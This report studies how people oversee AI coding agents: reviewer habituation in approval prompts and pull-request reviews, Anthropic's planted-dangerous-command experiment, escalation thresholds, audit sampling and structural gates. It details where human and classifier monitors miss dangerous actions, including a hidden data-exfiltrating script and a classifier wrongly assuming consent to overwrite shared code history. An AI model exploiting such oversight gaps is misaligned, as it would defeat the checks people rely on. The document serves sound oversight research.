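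The psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some. Researchers have to compare how often a person checks with how often they should. For the checkout page, they could vary how much harm a fault would do and how reliable the agent is, then record whether reviewers enter a discount code and look at the charge. A rational reviewer would test payment pages more often than company history pages and would check more after discovering that the agent had become less reliable, while a complacent reviewer would adjust too little. If a reviewer looks directly at the wrong charge and still approves the page, saving time is a poor explanation, since they have already done the check.

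Existing experiments support both accounts. People in the 1993 flight simulator noticed failures well when they had no other tasks, which is consistent with a sensible division of attention. But the group with constant reliability did badly, even though some of its members had a consistently poor system and so had good reason to keep checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking. They also corrected fewer if they had a favourable attitude to AI, which is harder to justify unless that attitude came from knowing how accurate the suggestions were.

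## What happened when people reviewed AI agents' work again and again

In 2026, two teams published figures on people who repeatedly review AI agents' work. Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a plainly dangerous command that appeared among ordinary ones. Most approved it even early in a session, and fewer refused after 50 prompts. An independent team found that people who reviewed agents' pull requests for up to six months gradually approved more and commented less. The team did not measure code quality, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

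### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

The earlier estimate of escaped faults drew on an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor had recruited the 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They answered approval prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

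The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well at any point in a session.

Most testers approved the command even early on, when only 17% stopped it. That share fell to about 5% after 50 prompts. If testers had refused at the early rate throughout, about 179 would have stopped the command and 874 would still have approved it. The decline therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 approvals, or 4%. If a break had completely restored the testers who had seen 50 prompts, 83% would still have approved the command, compared with about 95% without a break.

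Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The number of commands that both allowed, and the number that both blocked, can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

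The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only six (5%) of those it missed. If the two made their mistakes independently, the testers would catch six or fewer of the missed commands in less than one in a hundred experiments. Their true rate on these commands could still be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Adding a tester after the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

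For reviewers like these, the hit rate in the earlier formula for escaped faults should therefore be about 5% instead of 13.6%. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If most of the 116 misses came from three or four commands that look harmless, the overlap may have more to do with those commands than with people and classifiers in general.

### How far to trust the result

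Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in a low human score. The testers also had little reason to be careful. They weren't working on their own projects, and someone who believes a test environment contains nothing valuable may sensibly approve a command that would wipe it. It's also unclear how well they understood the commands, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in the announcement but paid developers in the caption on its chart.

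Users also normally know what they meant by their requests, an advantage over the classifier that the testers lacked because they were not working on their own projects. When Anthropic examined an earlier version's mistakes in March 2026, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, when one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Users may therefore catch more than 5% of what the classifier misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

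The comparison also lacks a false alarm rate for the human testers, though Anthropic found that the March version of its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

Without knowing how often the testers refused safe commands, nobody can tell whether they became less able to recognise danger or just less willing to object. If they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, their sensitivity (d') fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and by the end they could barely distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. If their refusals of safe commands fell from 4% to 0.7%, d' stayed at about 0.8 and they only became less willing to object (a stricter response criterion).

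It's also possible that no individual tester became less careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. If four-fifths of the testers read carefully and refused 20% of dangerous commands, while the rest clicked quickly and refused 5%, together they would refuse 17% early on. If only the quick ones got past 50 prompts, the late rate would be 5%, even though nobody had changed. To rule this out, the vendor would have to give every tester the same number of prompts and randomize the position of the dangerous one.

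The late figure is also based on few refusals. Given the overall rate of 13.6%, at most about 300 testers can have seen the command after 50 prompts, unless the rate rose above 17% at some point. About 15 of those 300 would have refused. Some real decline is likely, given how people respond to other long runs of uneventful signals, but its size is much less certain than the low overall refusal rate.

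### Seven months of agents' pull requests

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied ordinary reviews, without planted faults. They used records of pull requests that coding agents, including GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI Codex, submitted to public projects over seven months in 2025. The study covered the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews, a median of 17 each. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

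The share of reviews that approved the request rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. With every reviewer counted equally, it rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often, 28% approved less often, and 20% didn't change.

The researchers included comment-only reviews in the total, so an approval rate of about a third doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other two-thirds. A reviewer who approves every request after commenting twice has an approval rate of 33%, and one who approves every request after commenting once has a rate of 50%. Shorter discussions could therefore explain part of the rise.

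Yu and colleagues also report that the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They give the same figures for a comparison of the early and late halves and for a separate analysis of the first and last tenths. The figures are unlikely to be correct for both, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

That separate analysis produced a larger figure. The researchers pooled all the reviews, sorted them by their place in each reviewer's sequence, and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last.

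Sorted in this way, the tenths don't contain the same people. At least half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, and the first 17 reviews by all 400 people would make up at most 6,800 of the 11,429, or just under 60%. The last four tenths therefore come entirely from people who wrote more than 17. If these busier reviewers were more lenient from the start, the 14.5-point difference overstates how much reviewers changed. Even if every tenth contained the same people, a steady rise would make the difference between the first and last tenths nearly twice as large as the difference between the first and second halves. The rise of six or seven points is the safer figure because it comes from comparing each group of reviews with earlier ones by the same people.

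In the comparison by tenths, inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, also fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, or 22%, and the words in them fell from 18.6 to 13.5 per review. A comparison of each person's early and late reviews also found a decline that was unlikely to be due to chance, but the paper doesn't give its size.

Reviewers also took longer to respond. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was presumably waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading the code.

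### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best, after ruling out some simpler explanations. The typical agent pull request didn't get smaller, and reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone. In the same projects, approvals of human-written requests fell from 37.8% of reviews in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

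The comparison with human-written work makes it unlikely that reviewers simply became more lenient about everything, but the results would look much the same if the agents had improved and the human contributors hadn't. The comparison also uses monthly totals, and the people reviewing in June weren't necessarily those who reviewed in January. Only 26 reviewers had enough data to compare their own reviews over time.

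The researchers' main evidence for habituation is the fall in comments. They reason that someone whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. They also found that the more a person's approvals rose, the more their comments tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.56.

This argument is weak, because the number of comments depends on the faults in the code as well as the reviewer's effort. Reviewers find less to comment on in better code and approve more of it. An approval also usually needs less explanation than a request for changes, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose even if every reviewer read as carefully as before. And if a source has become more reliable, checking it somewhat less can be sensible.

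An ordinary improvement in the agents could explain the entire rise in approvals. If the share of faulty requests fell from 30% to about 20%, a reviewer who consistently objects to 80% of faulty requests and 10% of sound ones would object 6.7 percentage points less often, which matches the rise. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality and that developers updated all four main agents during 2025.

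The researchers tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passing of time. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a statistical model that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. Experience predicted approval, but the date hardly did. However, each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two well.

The results for individual agents don't settle the question either. Approvals of Copilot's requests rose by 9.1 points, while the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be due to chance. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approvals of Copilot, Devin and Codex each rose by about nine points. The researchers take this similarity as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but it could also mean that all three agents had improved.

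According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the steady 14% for human-written ones. This is some evidence that reviewers hadn't simply stopped caring, since more requests should then have gone through without review. But a review can be a single click, and projects merged agents' requests faster than human-written ones in every month of the study.

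Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by tracing later bug fixes in the same projects back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs. If reviewers became careless while the quality of the code stayed the same, a growing share of the pull requests they approved should have needed fixes. If the agents improved and the reviewers adjusted correctly, that share should have stayed level or fallen.

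### Refusals of plans and of single actions

In ordinary use, people refuse very few commands. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

As with any approval log, the 3% refusal rate for single actions doesn't measure how well people detect danger. It combines the hit rate H, the false alarm rate F and the share q of commands that are dangerous:

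refusal rate = q × H + (1 − q) × F

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse 0.1% of commands. A 3% refusal rate could come from a reviewer who catches every dangerous command and refuses 2.9% of the safe ones, or from one who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands and refuses 3% of the safe ones. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% between March and August also doesn't establish that users became less careful. The agent may have proposed better commands, or asked for approval of different ones.

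People have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. They may prefer another approach or have forgotten to mention a requirement, even if nothing in the plan is wrong, so 39% isn't a detection rate either. Plans are also easier to judge, because they describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The difference between the two rates is evidence that tiredness isn't the only reason for the 3%, since a user too tired to read commands would probably approve most plans too. But plans often come at the start of a task, when the user is fresher.

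Even careful researchers would struggle to decide which everyday refusals were correct. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by coding agents as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by using clearly dangerous commands.

Developers' own accounts suggest they review permission requests selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests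 to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. A developer who actually does this could approve 97% of prompts and still catch most of the dangerous ones.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

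Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful, either. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people who click without thinking may not notice that they do.

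### Independent tests of approval prompts

No independent team appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. Three other tests measured how often people approve requests they should refuse, and participants in all three did considerably better than Anthropic's testers.

The largest test was a browser game, described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. They made 409,000 decisions over more than 40,000 plays, and about a third of the commands were threats.

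*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer judged twelve requests from an agent, six of them unsafe. Twenty volunteers saw a conventional prompt with only a short description of the action.

In the third test, people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). In one version, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the agent's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

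| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | one per session | 14% | not reported |
| scalex.dev, players | about 34% | 66% | no overall figure |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |

The "bad" requests differ between the tests. In Yan's simulation they included a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people allowed and some may have welcomed. Only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling.

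The game's obviously destructive commands, such as an instruction to delete everything on the computer, are the closest comparison with Anthropic's clearly dangerous ones. Players missed 11.7% of them, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of theirs. The players had chosen a game about spotting threats, had no other task, and faced a threat in about a third of the commands. The testers were doing other work and had no warning. They probably failed mainly because they weren't looking for danger, and many might have recognised it if they had looked. This fits the flight simulator experiments, in which people noticed the automatic system's failures much better when watching it was their only task.

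A stricter criterion for refusing commands could explain the testers' result without any difference in their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. The volunteers who saw the conventional prompt had a d' of about 1.3 and a criterion of about 0.8. With the same d' and a criterion of 1.7, people would refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and about 1% of safe ones. People's criterion tends to rise when dangerous commands are rare.

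Even attentive reviewers can miss a harmful request when the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. In the game, players approved the command `npm run analyze` 65% of the time. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, which in this case sent data to an outside server. To see this, players had to read the script in the agent's history above the prompt.

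Hossain and colleagues tested how missing information affects reviewers' decisions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Information is also missing in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and 31 of them involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

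Extra suspicion also leads reviewers to block safe commands. The game's players refused 45% of requests to clear out a folder of generated files, a routine step before rebuilding a program. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Only the game provides evidence about whether reviewers get worse over time. Players improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end, whether they completed few commands or many. The game's author points out that players may have been rushing as time ran out.

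## How much work to send to a reviewer who tires

A reviewer who is sent more work catches more faults only if the extra items don't take too much attention from the rest. Nobody has measured how much work is too much for people who review AI output. In models that assume a steep loss of attention, sending only the riskiest items works better, provided that software can pick them out fairly well.

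### When output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of merging twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. (That average covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.)

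The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because more people were also contributing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many requests to handle. The requests also got longer, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
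| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Because the total also tripled, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This would fit reviewers having a fixed capacity for close review and quickly approving everything beyond it. But the AI reviewer may already have made the comments a person would have made.

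He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell six points, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Reversals are a crude measure because they miss defects that nobody noticed or that someone fixed another way. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its output probably increased more than it would at most companies.

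Close review didn't get faster. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, up from 63 before the increase. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its work to close review. AI-written code may also need more attention per request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written requests took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review.

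Most developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not use AI to choose what to review. Only 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan models a reviewer who approves or refuses a coding agent's actions and becomes less reliable as the requests add up:

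r(L) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, L − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, L is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor, r_min, at 0.2. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review C, after which the chance falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

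Software gives every action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the software allowed it or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so the best threshold may be somewhere between the extremes. Turan ran the model on 125 actions with three capacities.

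| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan tested no human reviewers. He assumed the fatigue curve, and he acknowledges that the benefit of escalating less follows directly from that assumption. The moderate agreement of 0.52 about which actions were risky also came from language models, which played cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers.

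The best shares also depend on an unusual set of actions. Turan chose mostly hard cases and counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous, including 52 that only needed someone's approval. When two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, a good policy has to escalate a large share of all actions. A developer whose agent mostly runs harmless commands might do best to review far fewer than 64% of them.

### When 40 items are better than 100

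Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 receives 100 checkout pages in random order, with Turan's slope and floor. They catch every fault in the first 25 pages. Over the next 40 their hit rate falls from 98% to 20%, with an average of 59%, and it stays at 20% for the last 35. If the faults are evenly spread, the reviewer catches

(25 + 23.6 + 7) / 100 = 55.6%

of them. A reviewer who receives only 40 pages catches (25 + 12.6) / 40, or 94%, of the faults in those pages, but none of the faults in the other 60.

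Sending 40 pages is therefore better only if 0.94 × s is more than 0.556, where s is the share of all faults that the 40 pages contain, so the automatic ranking has to put at least 59% of the faults in those pages. Forty pages chosen at random would contain 40% of the faults, and the reviewer would catch only 38% of the total.

Whether a real ranking is good enough depends on the type of fault. Suppose the reviewer reads every page that ProofJudge, the design critic described earlier, flags, and then random pages until they have read 40% of the total. Based on ProofJudge's published results, they would see about 71% of the pages with general faults, such as overlapping text, but only about 50% of those with local style faults. For local style faults, a reviewer who tires like Turan's would do better to read everything.

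The 59% doesn't depend on Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. If a rested reviewer caught 60% of faults and tired at the same rate, both totals would shrink by the same proportion. The speed of the decline matters much more. Reviewers as steady as the English mammogram readers would nearly always catch more faults if they were sent everything. The decline among Anthropic's testers was closer to Turan's curve, though tiredness may not have been the cause.

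The order of the work matters as well. In Turan's model, later pages can't harm the reviews of earlier ones. If the reviewer reads all 100 pages, starting with the riskiest, the first 40 therefore get the same attention as before, and the other 60 are reviewed at an average hit rate of 30%. With 59% of the faults in the first 40, the reviewer catches 68% of all faults, more than under either of the other plans.

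A strict limit is therefore most useful when the reviewer can't choose the order, as with approval prompts, which need an answer as they appear. For finished pages, sorting the queue by risk provides much of the same benefit. But the model doesn't account for the reviewer's time or any tiredness that lasts until the next day.

### Software that learns when to ask

A fixed threshold is the same for the first request of the day and the hundredth. In a field called learning to defer, software learns which cases to decide itself and which to give to a person. Earlier methods mostly assumed that the person was equally accurate all the time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that bases this choice on both the case and the number of cases the person has already handled.

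FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions. It earns a reward whenever the final answer is right, whether the person or the AI gave it, and penalties keep the person's share of the work within set limits. Because each case sent to the simulated person tires them, FALCON can learn not to send cases that the AI would probably get right.

The person's accuracy, w, follows a curve with a short warm-up and a longer decline. After n cases it is

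w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n / n_peak)² during the warm-up

w(n) = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid))) afterwards

where n_peak is the end of the warm-up, n_mid is the middle of the decline and k sets its steepness. One of the example curves starts at 90%, rises to 100% and sinks towards 70%. In a session of 100 cases, the peak would come at the fifth case and the middle of the decline at about the 38th.

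Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON against four earlier methods on four collections of images. Each method's score is roughly its average accuracy as the AI's share of cases goes from none to all.

| Images | Cases per session | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 100 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) | 100 | 63.3 | 64.4 |
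| Microscope images of mouse bone (MiceBone) | 100 | 84.6 | 86.1 |

The gains range from 0.9 to 3 points. Knowing the workload helped more when the person tired faster. On CIFAR-100, FALCON led by 2.5 points when the person's accuracy stayed above 80%, and by 4.2 points when it fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. FALCON had no extra training on either pattern.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure any real reviewers, even in the check they call a real-world human study. For that check, they took a curve from a 1997 experiment on reading mammograms, in which the share of cancers that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to a simulated person classifying colon tissue. The much larger English trial found no significant fall in the share of cancers detected, so the 1997 curve may be too steep even for mammograms.

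The simulated people also make mistakes at random, so they are as accurate on images that are hard for the AI as on easy ones. Real people often have trouble with the same cases as the AI, as Anthropic's testers seemed to. FALCON's gains would probably be smaller with such reviewers, because sending them a hard case would help less often.

### Setting the threshold

A team can escalate every item above a certain risk score or a fixed number of the riskiest items. With a fixed score, the queue grows with the output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a false alarm rate of 1% means one needless review in 100 harmless actions, but 10,000 in a million. A fixed number limits the reviewer's workload, but if an agent starts making many more mistakes than usual, some risky items won't fit, and someone has to decide in advance whether those wait or go ahead unread.

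Some experimental evidence supports choosing what to send to reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites 2025 research in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more than blanket oversight at the same 1% false alarm rate.

How much review a system needs also depends on how well its confidence scores pick out its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Since the two were almost equally accurate, the system that needed less review probably had scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones.

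That comparison comes from *READY or Not* (2026), which assumes that human review succeeds 90% of the time. Lowering this to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. The assumed success rate doesn't change with workload, so the calculation assigns more cases to a less reliable reviewer. This is the wrong response if the reviewer became less reliable because of too much work.

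Another way to set the threshold is to compare the time a check takes with the time lost to a missed error. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking all nine figures in a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours, so a full check is worthwhile if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. This comparison leaves out the attention that the check uses up.

Turan's curve can be used to estimate the cost of that attention in dollars. Suppose a check costs $5, an escaped fault costs $200 and the reviewer, already past their capacity, has a hit rate of 80%. Ignoring fatigue, they should check any page with more than about a 3% chance of a fault. But if 20 more pages are waiting, 5% of them faulty, checking one more page first lowers the hit rate on each of those 20 by two percentage points, at an expected cost of 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × $200, or $4. The check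 now costs $9, and the threshold rises to nearly 6%. A payment page with a 1% chance of a $2,000 fault would still be worth checking.

### Sampling what nobody read

If a team sends reviewers only the pages above a risk-score threshold, it learns nothing about the pages below it. When reviewers find many faults in the flagged pages, the critic may be catching nearly all the faults or missing just as many in the unflagged pages. The team can find out which by having reviewers read a random sample of the unflagged pages.

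In the ProofJudge example, the critic flagged 140 of 1,000 pages and passed 860, of which 41 were faulty. A random sample of 100 passed pages would contain about five faulty ones. If a reviewer finds exactly five, the best estimate is 43 faulty pages among the 860, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 97. If the reviewer finds none, there could still be about 25. Precision depends mainly on the sample size, so 100 pages from a batch of 86,000 would estimate the fault rate about as well.

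Reading pages at random is an inefficient way to find faults. About 42% of the flagged pages were faulty, compared with 5% of the rest, so a reviewer who reads a random page instead of a flagged one is much less likely to find a fault. A random sample does give the team an estimate of how common faults are, and it may include a fault that the critic can't detect. But it will usually miss very rare faults. If one page in 1,000 charges the wrong amount, a random sample of 100 pages has only about a 10% chance of including one.

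The estimate also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Someone who catches 60% of faults would find about three of the five, so the team would have to divide the count by 0.6. False alarms distort the estimate more. A reviewer who wrongly flags 10% of sound pages would raise nine or ten false alarms in the sample, about twice the number of real faults, so somebody has to confirm every flagged fault before counting it.

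Sampling can test whether people understand AI-produced work, as well as find faults in it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people would fail to explain a quarter of all pieces, a random sample of 17 would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure.

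In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) have a person review every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the others. They use the results of the random checks to adjust the threshold, aiming to keep the share of errors that nobody reviews close to a chosen target.

Suppose the target is for 10% of all errors to go unreviewed, and the person checks a random 5% of the decisions above the confidence threshold. Each error found in these checks represents about 20 errors, because the person sees only one in 20 of those decisions. Finding one raises the threshold by 17 steps, so that the person reviews more decisions. Finding an error below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. These adjustments balance when the target is met.

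This works even if the confidence scores are poor or the AI changes over time, though poor scores mean more reviewing. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the result differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η is the size of a step, γ the share of confident decisions that the person checks and n the expected number of errors. With both η and γ at 0.05, guaranteeing a result within two percentage points takes 2,000 errors. If 5% of pages are faulty, that means 40,000 pages. The method may settle sooner, but a small shop could not rely on the guarantee.

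The method also assumes that the person corrects every error they review. If they catch only 60% of those errors, they miss 36% of all errors, in addition to the 10% that nobody reviews. The threshold can't correct for this, because an error the reviewer misses looks the same in the records as a sound decision.

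## Gates that do not depend on attention

When a fault can be described exactly, a structural gate, which the system enforces, is usually more reliable than a person who has to notice the fault. But a gate can't stop faults that nobody thought to describe, and people often switch off gates that get in their way.

### Mistake-proofing, forcing functions and the hierarchy of controls

The idea comes from manufacturing. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, developed an approach to quality that relied on poka-yoke, Japanese for mistake-proofing. Grout and Downs retell one of his early examples in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*. A worker had to put a spring under each of two push buttons and sometimes forgot one. Under the new method, the worker first counted two springs into a small dish. If a spring remained in the dish after assembly, the worker knew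 one was missing from the device and could add it at once.

The worker still had to glance at the dish, but a later device at General Motors worked without anyone looking. A machine there welded nuts to metal panels, and the nuts were fed in out of the operator's sight. When the feed jammed, the machine ran without a nut, and sometimes nobody found out until someone tried to bolt a part to the finished car body. Engineers ran a wire through the part that held the nut, so that current flowed only if a nut was there, and the machine would not run without the current.

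Shingo distinguished three kinds of inspection. Judgment inspection sorts bad items from good ones after the work is done. Informative inspection uses inspection results to correct the process. Source inspection checks beforehand that the conditions for good work exist, as the wire does. Shingo considered source inspection ideal and cautioned against judgment inspection. A reviewer who reads finished checkout pages and sends back the bad ones is doing judgment inspection.

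Grout and Downs say that mistake-proofing works well against oversights and omissions, but that statistical sampling is better at catching defects caused by variation in a measurement. For example, a simple check can catch a checkout page with no postcode field, but tracking the loading time will work better if the page loads a little more slowly every week.

Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) uses the term "forcing function" for a constraint strong enough to prevent the wrong action. One type, the interlock, makes people do things in the right order. A microwave oven, for example, cuts its power as soon as someone opens the door. Another type, the lockout, keeps people away from danger, like a stairwell gate that stops people fleeing a fire from running past the ground floor into the basement. College of Wooster's lecture slides *DOET Chapter 4* (2025) give another example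 of an interlock, an online shop that takes an order only after the customer has entered shipping and billing details.

Occupational safety experts have turned the same preference into a ranking. The *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists five ways to deal with a hazard, from best to worst: eliminating it, substituting something safer, engineering controls such as barriers, administrative controls, and protective equipment. The top three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction". Job rotation, rest breaks and slower production lines are administrative controls, so many of the obvious remedies for a tired reviewer rank fourth.

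The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* similarly puts interlocks among the stronger actions, checklists in the middle and double checks among the weaker ones. Both rankings are rules of thumb rather than measurements. Gates also need people to maintain them. In Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls*, NIOSH's Bach points out that some engineering controls need filter changes and maintenance inspections. A test for the checkout page likewise needs updating whenever the shop changes its prices or rules.

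### Four kinds of gate on the checkout page

In *Mistake proofing*, Grout (2006) says design changes can prevent errors, detect them before they do harm, let a process fail safely, or make the working environment less prone to error. Gates for AI output can similarly make a fault impossible, block work that fails a check, require evidence, or limit the damage.

The discount fault is possible because the agent writes one piece of code to show the total and another to charge the card. The shop could instead give the agent a ready-made payment component that calculates the amount once and uses it for both, and it could reject pages that don't use the component. The amount shown would then always match the amount charged, though both would be wrong if the component had the wrong rule.

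Withholding permissions also makes some faults impossible. An agent without a password for the live payment system can't charge a real card, whatever instructions it receives. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), engineers at the self-driving company Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything inside it. These restrictions add work and limit what the agent can do. Anthropic calls its sandbox, a closed environment for the agent's tools, safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

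A check that blocks is the software version of the wire at General Motors. A functional test that pays with a discount code and checks the charge becomes a structural gate once the code repository blocks any change that fails it from being merged. Otherwise, a failed test is only a warning, which a developer in a hurry can ignore. Anthropic's automatic classifier also blocks, but it uses a model's judgement instead of a fixed rule.

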